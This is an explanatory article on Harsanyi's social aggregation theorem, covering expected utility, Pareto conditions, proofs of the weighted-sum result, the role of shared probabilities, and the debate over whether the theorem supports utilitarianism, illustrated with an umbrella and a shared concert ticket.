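# Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and its extension to agents with differing beliefs

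## Utility, probability and unanimous preference

Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy about how a society's preferences relate to those of its members. In outline, if the society and every individual in it maximise expected utility, and the society respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

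The economist John Harsanyi asked how a rational, impartial person should combine the utilities of separate people when judging the welfare of them all. He raised the question in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and treated it more fully in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Economists of the time broadly agreed that social welfare should rise when one person gains and nobody loses, but they put no other restriction on how utilities should be combined. Harsanyi derived a further restriction from the way rational people choose when they do not know what will happen. This approach was new, since uncertainty plays no part in the classical works on social welfare, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) remark in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

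### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, as decision theorists use the word, is a list of possible outcomes together with the probability of each. A person's utility for an outcome is a number, and the more she prefers the outcome, the higher the number. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. If lottery p yields the outcomes x₁, …, xₖ with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, then

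U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

A person who maximises expected utility prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of an expected utility calculation. Ann can carry an umbrella on a long walk or leave it at home. The probability of rain is 0.6. Her utility is 10 for walking dry with her hands free, 5 for walking dry with the umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery with expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Carrying it gives her 5 whatever the weather, so she carries it.

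In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences between lotteries that satisfy a few axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Under completeness, a person can rank any two lotteries or hold them equally good. Under transitivity, if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Under continuity, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. Under independence, adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options does not change which she prefers.

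If Ann's preferences satisfy these axioms, an observer can build her utility scale from her choices. The observer assigns 1 to the best outcome (dry, hands free) and 0 to the worst (wet), then looks for the gamble between them that Ann finds exactly as good as carrying the umbrella for certain. If that gamble gives a one-half chance of the best outcome, the utility of carrying the umbrella is 0.5, or 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

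The averaging formula then follows by substitution. Suppose a friend might take the umbrella from Ann, so that she has an even chance of walking dry with it or without it. She is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so that gamble can replace the first of her two possible outcomes. Her total chance of the best outcome is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and her chance of the worst is 0.25. By construction, the utility of her lottery equals her chance of the best outcome, 0.75, which is also the average of the two original utilities, 0.5 and 1. In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi singles out the assumption that a lottery can be replaced by an equally good one as the decisive one. Without it, the utilities would show only the order of Ann's preferences.

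The lecture slides *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) state that, for a finite set of outcomes, preferences satisfy the axioms (with a near-equivalent of continuity) if and only if some utility function represents them in the expected-utility form. Assuming that someone maximises expected utility therefore means assuming that her preferences obey the axioms, and she need not calculate anything. She need not be selfish either, since a preference for giving money away also fits the theory. The theory often fails to predict what people do, and Harsanyi himself mentioned the love of danger as one reason. He and later writers use it mainly as an account of how a rational person should choose.

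### Rescaling a utility function

The endpoints of Ann's scale, 0 and 10, were arbitrary. If we multiply each of her utilities by 2 and add 3, the outcomes score 23, 13 and 3. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 13 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 23 = 11, so she still carries it. Every function aU + b with a positive ranks lotteries the same way as U, because probabilities add up to one and the expected value of aU + b is therefore a times the expected value of U, plus b.

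A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change the preferences that the numbers represent. The Stanford entry replaces 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2. The ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for carrying it. On this scale, carrying the umbrella lies one third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so a person with these utilities would swap it for any gamble between the two with more than a one-in-three chance of the best. Ann would need more than a one-in-two chance. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so this person would leave it and Ann would carry it.

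Rescaling therefore preserves the ratios between differences in one person's utility, and comparisons of these differences correspond to preferences between gambles. Suppose the step from A to A′ is larger on someone's utility scale than the step from B to B′. Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this is equivalent to her preferring an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. Whether such differences also measure how much better off she would be is contested.

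The construction does not relate Ann's utility scale to anyone else's. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 leaves his preferences unchanged, but any sum of his utilities and Ann's will then reflect his preferences almost entirely. Harsanyi therefore insisted that different people's utilities be in a common unit before they are added without further adjustment. Their zero points matter less, since moving a zero adds the same constant to every option. A weight, the number that multiplies a person's utility in the collective sum, can offset a change of unit. If Bob's utilities grow a hundredfold, dividing his weight by 100 leaves the collective ranking unchanged. A weight is therefore meaningless until the scale it applies to is fixed.

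### Given and personal probabilities

So far the probability of rain has been given, like the odds on a roulette wheel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated all probabilities this way, as part of the description of the lottery. Most real choices are more like a bet on a horse race, where the probabilities are not given. Economists call the roulette case "risk" and the horse-race case "uncertainty".

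Leonard Savage, an American statistician, worked out the theory for the horse-race case in 1954. It needs three terms. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser cannot control and that affects what she gets. An outcome is what she ends up with and cares about for its own sake (Savage said "consequence"). An act is something she can choose, and for the purposes of the theory it is simply a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. In Ann's case there are two acts and two states:

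| Act | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | dry, with umbrella (5) | dry, with umbrella (5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry, hands free (10) |

The numbers in brackets are her utilities. No probabilities appear in the description of either act, and Savage's achievement was to recover them from preferences. If a person's preferences between acts satisfy his seven axioms, there is a utility function V over outcomes and a probability q(s) for each state s such that she ranks every act g by

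V(g) = q(s₁)V(x₁) + … + q(sₖ)V(xₖ),

where xⱼ is the outcome of g in state sⱼ. (The finite sum is a simplification, since Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states.) The utility function can be rescaled as before. The probabilities cannot: only one assignment fits her preferences, and decision theorists read it as her beliefs.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter method in 1963. In their version, an act yields a lottery with known odds in each state, such as a bet on a roulette wheel, and these known odds can be used to measure belief. If Ann is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a wheel stops on red, and red covers 60 per cent of the wheel, then her personal probability of rain is 0.6, provided that the prize is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. Their method works with a handful of states and needs much simpler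 proofs.

Personal probabilities can differ from one person to the next. Suppose Bob has the same utilities as Ann but assigns rain a probability of 0.3. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to him and carrying it is worth 5, so he leaves it, unlike Ann. Both are rational by Savage's standard, because his axioms require each person's preferences to be consistent but do not require two people to share beliefs. This kind of disagreement cannot arise when the probabilities are given. Harsanyi's theorem assumes given probabilities, as Mongin and Pivato stress, and much of the later argument about it concerns what happens without that assumption.

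### The Pareto conditions

The other ingredient of the theorem is a connection between what individuals prefer and what society prefers. "Society" here need not be a parliament or any other body. In the 1955 paper Harsanyi used "social preferences" for one person's considered judgements about social welfare, so that two people could have different ones. The conditions that link these judgements to the preferences of individuals carry the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and there are three of them:

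- Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is society.
- Weak Pareto: if every individual prefers the first option to the second, so does society.
- Strong Pareto: if at least one individual prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

Authors use different names for these conditions. Mongin and Pivato call the last one strict Pareto, and others reserve "strong Pareto" for that condition combined with indifference.

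Pareto indifference, weak Pareto and strong Pareto exclude different things. A society that ranks options by the sum of its members' utilities and breaks ties in favour of grand monuments satisfies strong Pareto but violates Pareto indifference, because it has a preference where all its members are indifferent. Harsanyi's purpose was partly to rule this out, since he wanted social judgements to rest only on the interests of individuals, not on those of the state or of culture as such. Pareto indifference alone is too weak, however, because a society that preferred whatever its members unanimously disliked would still satisfy it. Weak Pareto excludes that society but allows one that copies Ann's preferences and ignores Bob's. Strong Pareto excludes that too, because Bob's preference must decide whenever Ann is indifferent.

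Harsanyi derived his result from Pareto indifference and suggested adding the strong condition for anyone who wanted to rule out negative weights. He also allowed readers who distrusted people's actual preferences to substitute the ones they would have with perfect information and perfect logic. This substitution causes a problem when people's beliefs differ, because perfect information, taken strictly, would remove all uncertainty and leave no differing probabilities to reconcile.

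### Judging before and after the uncertainty resolves

A Pareto condition can apply to options before or after uncertainty is resolved. Suppose Ann and Bob jointly own one concert ticket. They can toss a fair coin for it, or sell it and split the money. Each has a utility of 10 for the concert, 4 for half the money and 0 for nothing, in a common unit. Before the toss, each expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from the coin and 4 from the sale, so both prefer to toss. Economists call this the ex ante judgement. The ex post judgement is based on what people actually receive. After the toss, the winner still prefers having tossed, but the loser would rather have sold, so they do not unanimously prefer either option.

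The ex ante Pareto condition applies to the first kind of judgement. It requires society to prefer an option whenever everyone prefers it, each judging by their own beliefs before the uncertainty resolves. Under this condition, society must favour the toss. The ex post condition applies only to final outcomes. To rank the toss against the sale, a society that starts from outcomes also needs a way of valuing each outcome as a whole and a rule for choosing between uncertain prospects.

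A society may disagree with its members if it values each outcome by the utility of whoever fares worse in it and maximises the expected value of this number. The toss scores 0 whichever way the coin lands, and the sale scores 4, so this society chooses the sale even though Ann and Bob both prefer the toss. It still satisfies weak Pareto ex post, because it never rejects an outcome that is better for everybody. A society that adds utilities does not face this conflict. It values the toss at 10 on either heads or tails and the sale at 8, so it prefers the toss, as its members do.

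Ann and Bob must assign the same odds to a fair coin. Mongin and Pivato explain that a society can respect ex ante unanimity and still choose rationally on the basis of outcomes if everyone uses the same probabilities, but that it generally cannot do both if their probabilities differ.

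## What Harsanyi's theorem says and why it is true

The theorem concerns a fixed group of n individuals and a fixed set of outcomes. The individuals rank lotteries over these outcomes, and so does society. There are three premises:

- Each individual maximises expected utility. Write U₁, …, Uₙ for their utility functions.
- Society also maximises expected utility. Write W for its utility function.
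- Society satisfies Pareto indifference: it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

It follows that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant does not affect any ranking, so society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. The premises do not determine the size of the weights, or even whether they are positive. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter dating from 1991, calls the theorem a "single-profile" result, meaning that it takes one preference ordering for each individual and one for society. If Ann's tastes changed, the theorem would apply again, possibly with different weights for everybody.

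### The theorem in a small case

Ann and Bob's concert ticket shows how the premises produce the formula. Suppose that the box office will also exchange the ticket for two seats with a poor view. There are then four outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ann goes to the concert | 10 | 0 |
| B: Bob goes to the concert | 0 | 10 |
| C: they sell the ticket and split the money | 4 | 4 |
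| D: they exchange it for two poor seats | 5 | 5 |

A fair coin toss between A and B gives both people an expected utility of 5, the same as D. They are both indifferent between the toss and D, so society is too, by Pareto indifference. Since society maximises expected utility, W(D) must equal ½W(A) + ½W(B).

Society can still assign any utilities it likes to A, B and C. The formula has three unknowns (Ann's weight, Bob's weight and the constant), which are enough to match those three utilities. It then also gives the right value for D, because D's utilities are halfway between those of A and B for both people. The general proof shows that this always works, because Pareto indifference rules out exactly those social utilities that no weights and constant could match.

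### A proof for finitely many outcomes

The following argument is essentially that of Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, who adapted it from the economist Peter Hammond. Let the outcomes be x₁, …, xₘ. A change of probabilities is a list d = (d₁, …, dₘ) of the amounts added to the probability of each outcome. These amounts sum to zero, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The change raises individual i's expected utility by

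d·Uᵢ = d₁Uᵢ(x₁) + … + dₘUᵢ(xₘ),

and it raises society's by d·W, calculated in the same way.

**Step 1.** Suppose a change d in the probabilities leaves every individual's expected utility fixed, so that d·Uᵢ = 0 for all i. Start from the lottery that gives each of the m outcomes probability 1/m, and add a nonzero multiple of d small enough to keep every probability positive. Every individual is indifferent between the two lotteries, so by Pareto indifference society is too, and therefore d·W = 0.

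**Step 2.** Among all combinations of the form a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, choose the one that minimizes the sum of squared differences from W over the m outcomes, as in linear regression. Let r be the list of remaining differences, W minus this combination. The entries of r sum to zero, and r·Uᵢ = 0 for every individual i, because otherwise a small adjustment to b or to one of the weights would bring the combination closer to W.

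**Step 3.** The list r is therefore a change of probabilities that no individual cares about, so r·W = 0 by step 1. Since W is the combination plus r, and r multiplied by the combination is zero, r·W also equals r·r, the sum of the squares of r's entries. This sum is zero only if every entry of r is zero, so W equals the combination.

*Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a short proof that also covers infinitely many outcomes. Pareto indifference implies that society's utility for a lottery is some function F of the list of the individuals' expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries, the individuals' expected utilities mix in the same proportions, and so does society's utility. The value of F at a mixture of two lists must therefore be the same mixture of its values at those lists, and only weighted sums plus a constant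 have this property. The minimum, for example, lacks it, because it is 0 at both (10, 0) and (0, 10) but 5 at their midpoint, (5, 5).

These proofs also repair Harsanyi's own. According to *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (Border, 1985), Harsanyi relied on implicit assumptions that the result does not need. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) identifies one of them, that for every individual there is a pair of lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. The argument above does not use this assumption, but the assumption affects whether the weights are unique.

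### A society that looks to the worse-off

The society that maximises the expected value of the lower of its members' utilities prefers C to a fair toss between A and B, although the toss gives each person an expected utility of 5 instead of 4.

If D is available, this society breaks Pareto indifference as well. Ann and Bob are indifferent between the toss and D, but society values the toss at 0 and D at 5, so no choice of weights can reproduce its preferences.

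If A, B and C are the only outcomes, the case is odder. No two different lotteries over these three outcomes give both Ann and Bob the same expected utilities, so Pareto indifference holds trivially. The theorem then applies, and solving for the weights gives

W = 20 − 2U(Ann) − 2U(Bob).

This formula gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, the same values as the minimum. On these three outcomes, a society that maximises the expected minimum therefore has the same preferences as one that minimises the expected total of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Pareto indifference alone does not rule out such a society.

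A different rule takes each person's expected utility first and then the minimum. It values the toss at 5 and C at 4, so it ranks the toss above C, as Ann and Bob do. However, it scores A and B at 0 each and a toss between them at 5, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. This egalitarian rule satisfies Pareto indifference and weak Pareto. It violates strong Pareto because a gain that goes only to the person who already expects more does not raise the minimum. It also gives up the premise that society maximises expected utility, and philosophers and economists disagree on the moral question of whether that is a fault.

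### The signs of the weights

To see how a Pareto condition controls a weight, take a lottery G that gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ann's expected utility from G is 6 and Bob's is 4. Compared with C, which gives each of them 4, G is better for Ann and no different for Bob. By the formula,

W(G) − W(C) = a(Ann) × (6 − 4) = 2a(Ann).

Ann's weight is therefore positive exactly when society prefers G to C. Strong Pareto requires that preference, since Ann prefers G and nobody prefers C. If society instead maximises the expected minimum, G has value 0 and C has value 4, so Ann's weight is −2, which agrees with the formula above.

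A further condition, which some economists call semistrong Pareto, requires society to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does. Applying it in both directions gives Pareto indifference. It also requires society to rank G at least as high as C, so Ann's weight may be zero but cannot be negative.

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, work out what each condition implies in general, including cases where no pair of lotteries isolates a single person. Their results for a society that maximises expected utility are as follows:

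| Condition on society | Weights that reproduce its preferences |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | exist, but may have any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | can all be zero or positive |
| Pareto indifference and strong Pareto | can all be positive |
| Weak Pareto, if all individuals share at least one strict preference | can all be zero or positive, with at least one positive |
| Strong Pareto, if all individuals share at least one strict preference | can all be positive |

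The shared strict preference matters because without it a Pareto condition may never apply. In one of De Meyer and Mongin's two examples, Ann's and Bob's preferences are exactly opposed, so neither can gain without a loss to the other. Weak and strong Pareto then require nothing, and society may rank outcomes by something that neither of them cares about. In the other example, Bob is indifferent between all outcomes and society's preferences are the reverse of Ann's. This society satisfies Pareto indifference, and it satisfies weak Pareto because Bob never strictly prefers anything, but its preferences can be represented only by giving Ann a negative weight.

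If everyone strictly prefers some lottery to another, weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference, so the theorem does not need Pareto indifference as a separate premise. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives the argument. Suppose everyone is indifferent between lotteries p and q, and everyone strictly prefers lottery s to lottery t. Mix a small chance of s into p, and the same small chance of t into q. Everyone now prefers the mixture containing p, so society does too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity society cannot strictly prefer q to p. Swapping s and t shows in the same way that society cannot strictly prefer p to q.

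This argument also applies to the society that adds up utilities and breaks ties in favour of grand monuments. That society satisfies strong Pareto and violates Pareto indifference, but it is not a counterexample because it does not maximise expected utility. No society that does so can use a concern only to break ties. Suppose M and N have the same sum of utilities, L has a lower sum, and the society prefers M to N only because M includes a monument. Continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between M and L to N. But any chance of L brings the expected sum below N's, so the society rejects every such gamble.

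### When the weights are unique

Comparing G with C gave Ann's weight as well as its sign, because Bob was indifferent between the two. Individuals have independent prospects if, for each of them, there are two lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Coulhon and Mongin show that, for fixed utility functions, the weights and the constant are unique if and only if this condition holds. Pivato notes in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that the weights are unique only up to a common factor if society's utility scale is left open. For example, doubling every weight leaves society's ranking unchanged.

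Prospects are not independent if one person's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's, plus a constant. Suppose Cleo joins Ann and Bob and has the same utilities as Ann. Then the social utility function 2U(Ann) + U(Bob) gives the same preferences as one with weights of 1 for each of the three, or one with weights of 3 for Ann, −1 for Cleo and 1 for Bob. The table therefore lists only the existence of positive weights, since other weights that give the same preferences may be zero or negative.

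Coulhon and Mongin suggested assigning zero weight to some individuals until the rest had independent prospects. This gives unique weights for those who remain, but there may be several ways to choose who remains. Either Ann or Cleo could keep a weight of 2 while the other received 0, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice. In their 1989 article, they also claimed that when prospects are not independent, there might be no set of all-positive weights, even under strong Pareto. The 1995 proof disproves this.

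Even unique weights apply only to one set of preferences and one choice of utility scales. To get weights that don't change with the utility functions, Coulhon and Mongin consider a rule that assigns a social utility function to every possible list of individual utility functions. Their main condition is that if each person gets the same utility from outcome x under one list as from outcome y under another, x and y must also have the same social utility under their respective lists. If the individual and social functions all have the expected-utility form, the rule must then use the same weights for every list. The weights must also be equal if the rule satisfies anonymity, which requires that exchanging two people's utility functions makes no difference. d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights while holding preferences fixed and varying only the utility scales that represent them.

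These extensions require more than Harsanyi's premises do. They make social preferences depend on the utility numbers themselves, so rescaling Bob's utility changes his influence even though his preferences stay the same.

### Choosing one option from a set

Harsanyi's theorem is easily confused with a geometric fact about Pareto-optimal choices. If the available options include every lottery over them, each Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this fact does not assume that society maximises expected utility, or even that it has preferences.

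We can see why the theorem holds by plotting each option by the expected utilities it gives Ann and Bob. If the only options are A, B, C and lotteries over them, the attainable pairs form the triangle below. T is the fair coin toss between A and B.

```
Bob's expected utility

10 B
 9 | .*
 8 |   . *
 7 |     .  *
 6 |       .   *
 5 |         .    T
 4 |           C     *
 3 |               .    *
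 2 |                    .  *
 1 |                        . *
 0 +-----------------------------A
   0              5              10   Ann's expected utility
```

The Pareto-optimal choices lie on the side from B to A, marked with asterisks. Ann can gain along that side only if Bob loses. Their utilities add up to 10 at every point on it and to less everywhere else in the triangle, so each of these choices maximises the equally weighted sum.

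For a general proof, let v be the point that represents a Pareto-optimal choice. Let S be the set of attainable points, and let Q be the set of points, attainable or not, at which Ann and Bob are both better off than at v. Both sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the same set stays inside that set. S is convex because the options include lotteries. The two sets do not overlap, because v is Pareto-optimal.

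By the separating-hyperplane theorem, a standard result that De Meyer and Mongin also use, there is a line with S on one side and Q on the other. The line gives a pair of weights, not both zero, under which every point in Q scores at least as high as every point in S. Neither weight can be negative, because Ann's and Bob's utilities can grow without limit inside Q, and a negative weight would then give some points in Q a lower score than any in S. Since Q contains points as close to v as we like, v must also score at least as high as every point in S. The line through v with these weights is therefore a supporting line of S, meaning that it touches S without cutting into it. The same proof works for more than two people, using a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent instead of a line.

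The proof depends on lotteries. Suppose Ann and Bob have no coin and must choose A, B or C. Then C is Pareto-optimal, because A and B are each worse for one of them. But C does not have the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights. If Ann's weight w is at least as large as Bob's, C scores at most 8w and A scores 10w. If Bob's is larger, B beats C in the same way. Once lotteries are allowed, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the coin toss is better for both.

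#### Zero weights

If both weights are positive, any choice that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because an option that was better for one person and no worse for the other would have a higher sum. This can fail if one weight is zero. For example, we can add an outcome E, with utilities (10, 3), in which Ann goes to the concert and Bob hears it on the radio. If Ann's weight is 1 and Bob's is 0, A and E both score 10, so the rule permits A even though E is better for Bob and no worse for Ann. With a zero weight, the rule guarantees only weak optimality, meaning that no available option is better for everybody. A is weakly optimal because nothing gives Ann more than 10.

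With finitely many outcomes, we can always avoid zero weights for a fully Pareto-optimal choice. The attainable set then has straight sides and corners. If the supporting line at the chosen point gives Bob zero weight, we can tilt it slightly so that both weights are positive and it still touches the set at that point. With infinitely many outcomes, the set may be curved. If it is a disc, its rightmost point is Pareto-optimal, but only a vertical line touches the disc there, so Bob's weight must be zero.

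#### Why this does not establish Harsanyi's theorem

The weights in the geometric result may change from one set of options to the next. One example is the rule that maximises the smaller of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Offered A, B, C and all lotteries over them, it selects the fair toss, which maximises the sum with equal weights. If Ann and Bob instead own a ticket for another concert, worth 10 to Ann and 5 to Bob, the rule gives Ann the ticket with probability 1/3 and Bob with probability 2/3, so that each expects 10/3. This choice is also Pareto-optimal, but it maximises a weighted sum only if Bob's weight is twice Ann's.

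Every choice this rule makes maximises some weighted sum, but no single set of weights fits all the choices. Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights for society's whole ranking, which requires the premise that society maximises expected utility.

A supporting line may also fail to single out one choice. A comment under the post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* describes two parties, one who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one who wants to turn it into staples. Each assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning if they fight. Both prefer a fair lottery between the two outcomes to fighting, because the lottery gives each an expected utility of 0.5. With equal weights, the lottery maximises the weighted sum, but so do certain paperclips and certain staples. A collective that strictly preferred the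 lottery to both certain outcomes would not maximise expected utility. The parties may have a good reason to insist on a lottery, but that reason cannot come from the weighted sum.

### Where the proof uses shared probabilities

Step 1 of the proof of Harsanyi's theorem uses the same list of probability changes, d, for everyone. Ann's expected utility changes by d·U(Ann), Bob's by d·U(Bob) and society's by d·W. If Ann and Bob assigned different probabilities to an event, a change in what happens in that event would affect their calculations differently, and no single list d would describe both effects.

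The same assumption makes it possible to read the formula as a statement about outcomes. If everyone assigns rain a probability of 0.6, what happens in the rain contributes

0.6 × a(Ann) × U(Ann) + 0.6 × a(Bob) × U(Bob) = 0.6 × [a(Ann) × U(Ann) + a(Bob) × U(Bob)]

to the weighted sum. Society can use 0.6 as its own probability and the expression in square brackets as its own utility. If Bob's probability is 0.3, there is no common factor to take out, and in general society cannot separate the sum into a probability and a utility that would serve for every act.

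Harsanyi took the probabilities as given, but it is enough that they are the same for everyone. Mongin and Pivato note that the theorem also holds in Savage's framework if the individuals and society all have the same personal probabilities.

The geometric result still holds when Ann and Bob have different beliefs, provided they agree on the odds of the coin or wheel that mixes their options. This agreement makes the attainable set convex. Even if each person's expected utilities are calculated from that person's own beliefs, every Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities.

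## Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi took his theorem to be an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides the textbook version of this view into three claims: well-being consists in pleasure, the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being, and people ought to bring about as much good as they can. The theorem bears only on the second claim. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person but never explained why, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Mill and Sidgwick also took this step for granted.

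### The case for Harsanyi's reading

Prioritarianism, a well-known rival to summing, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian society might add the square roots of Ann's and Bob's utilities. If either of them gets the concert ticket, the score is √10 + √0, or about 3.2, so a fair toss also has an expected score of about 3.2. Selling the ticket scores √4 + √4 = 4. A society that maximises the expected score therefore sells the ticket, although Ann and Bob both prefer the toss and nobody else gains from the decision.

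The theorem extends this point to every rival rule. If a society's preferences cannot be represented by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, the society either fails to maximise expected utility or violates Pareto indifference. Anyone who favours such a rule must explain why society may choose less coherently than its members do, or why it may prefer one option to another when every member is indifferent between them. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum, so relaxing the condition slightly does not help much.

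### Whether utility measures well-being

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but wrote in 1977 that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. The utility scale is built from choices between gambles, so Ann's utility of 4 for half the money does not imply that half the money makes her 40 per cent as well off as the concert does.

Suppose that we could measure well-being in some other way, and that each person's well-being turned out to be the square of their utility divided by 10. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, but they space them differently:

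| Outcome | Utility (Ann, Bob) | Total utility | Well-being (Ann, Bob) | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the concert | 10, 0 | 10 | 10, 0 | 10 |
| They sell the ticket | 4, 4 | 8 | 1.6, 1.6 | 3.2 |
| They take two poor seats | 5, 5 | 10 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 |

A society that weights their utilities equally is indifferent between sending Ann to the concert and taking the poor seats, although total well-being is twice as high if Ann goes. If the poor seats were slightly better, it would choose them.

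Weymark developed the objection in his study of the debate. The axioms of expected utility concern only how a person ranks lotteries. Economists use the expected-utility scale because it is convenient, but we could record the same preferences on the well-being scale. Harsanyi's society would then rank riskless outcomes by adding the square roots of people's well-being, which is the prioritarian formula. Weymark concluded that the linearity of the social formula has no significance.

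One reply is that gambles do reveal the size of gains and losses in well-being. On this view, a rational person prefers one fifty-fifty gamble to another exactly when it offers the greater total gain. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, consider this reply consistent but think it begs the question, because it assumes the connection that Sen doubted. John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi using ideas from measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still finds their defence inadequate on normative grounds.

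Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a less direct argument. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's well-being, obtained without reference to risk, and who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while maximising expected utility and satisfying Pareto indifference.

The measure in the table fails this test. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the poor seats and a fair toss for the good one, so the utilitarian must be indifferent too. But total well-being is 10 whoever wins the toss and 5 with the poor seats, so the utilitarian prefers both possible results of the toss to the poor seats. If she maximises expected utility, she must also prefer the toss.

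Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, under some further conditions, every measure of well-being fails unless it matches the expected-utility scale. The plain sum of well-being represents the utilitarian's ranking, and by Harsanyi's theorem so does a weighted sum of utilities. If people's levels of well-being can vary continuously and independently of one another, the two sums can rank all outcomes the same way only if each person's well-being is a rescaling of their utility. Any other society that meets Harsanyi's premises must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

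A critic can still say that the toss is better than the poor seats, because Ann and Bob are too cautious about their own well-being. But this critic rejects the Pareto condition, which is a different objection from Sen's. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would dismiss Harsanyi's conditions as irrelevant to utilitarianism, although they regard doubts about the conditions themselves as serious.

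Greaves questions whether there was ever a separate scale for utility to match. She argues that what the early utilitarians wrote about well-being fits several scales equally well, so it does not settle how much better one outcome is for a person than another. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to choose the expected-utility scale and ask whether utilitarianism was true on it. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup", though she presents her account of what "well-being" meant as tentative. Her reply will not persuade someone who thinks pleasures have measurable intensities, since those would supply an independent scale.

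### Choosing the weights

Even if utility measures each person's well-being, Harsanyi's premises don't determine the size of the weights, which can change which option society prefers. With equal weights, sending Ann to the concert scores 10 and selling the ticket scores 8. If Bob's weight is twice Ann's, the concert still scores 10 but selling the ticket scores 12. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) make the general point in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that, unless strong Pareto already ranks two lotteries, knowing that the weights are positive does not determine which one society prefers.

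Requiring equal weights does not solve this problem, because the requirement depends on the scales. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by 3, the equally weighted sums change:

| Outcome | Sum on the original scales | Sum with Bob's utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the concert | 10 | 10 |
| Bob goes to the concert | 10 | 30 |
| They sell the ticket | 8 | 16 |

On the original scales, society is indifferent between giving the ticket to Ann and giving it to Bob, and prefers either to selling it. With Bob's utilities tripled, society most prefers giving the ticket to Bob, then selling it, then giving it to Ann. The choices Ann and Bob would make for themselves do not show which scales are right.

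We could fix the scales by a rule, such as setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. The concert then counts equally for Ann and Bob. But suppose we add an outcome in which Bob alone meets the band, worth 40 to him on his original scale and 0 to Ann. The concert now scores 1 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob. Society therefore gives Ann the ticket, even though neither person's feelings about the concert have changed and Bob may never get the chance to meet the band.

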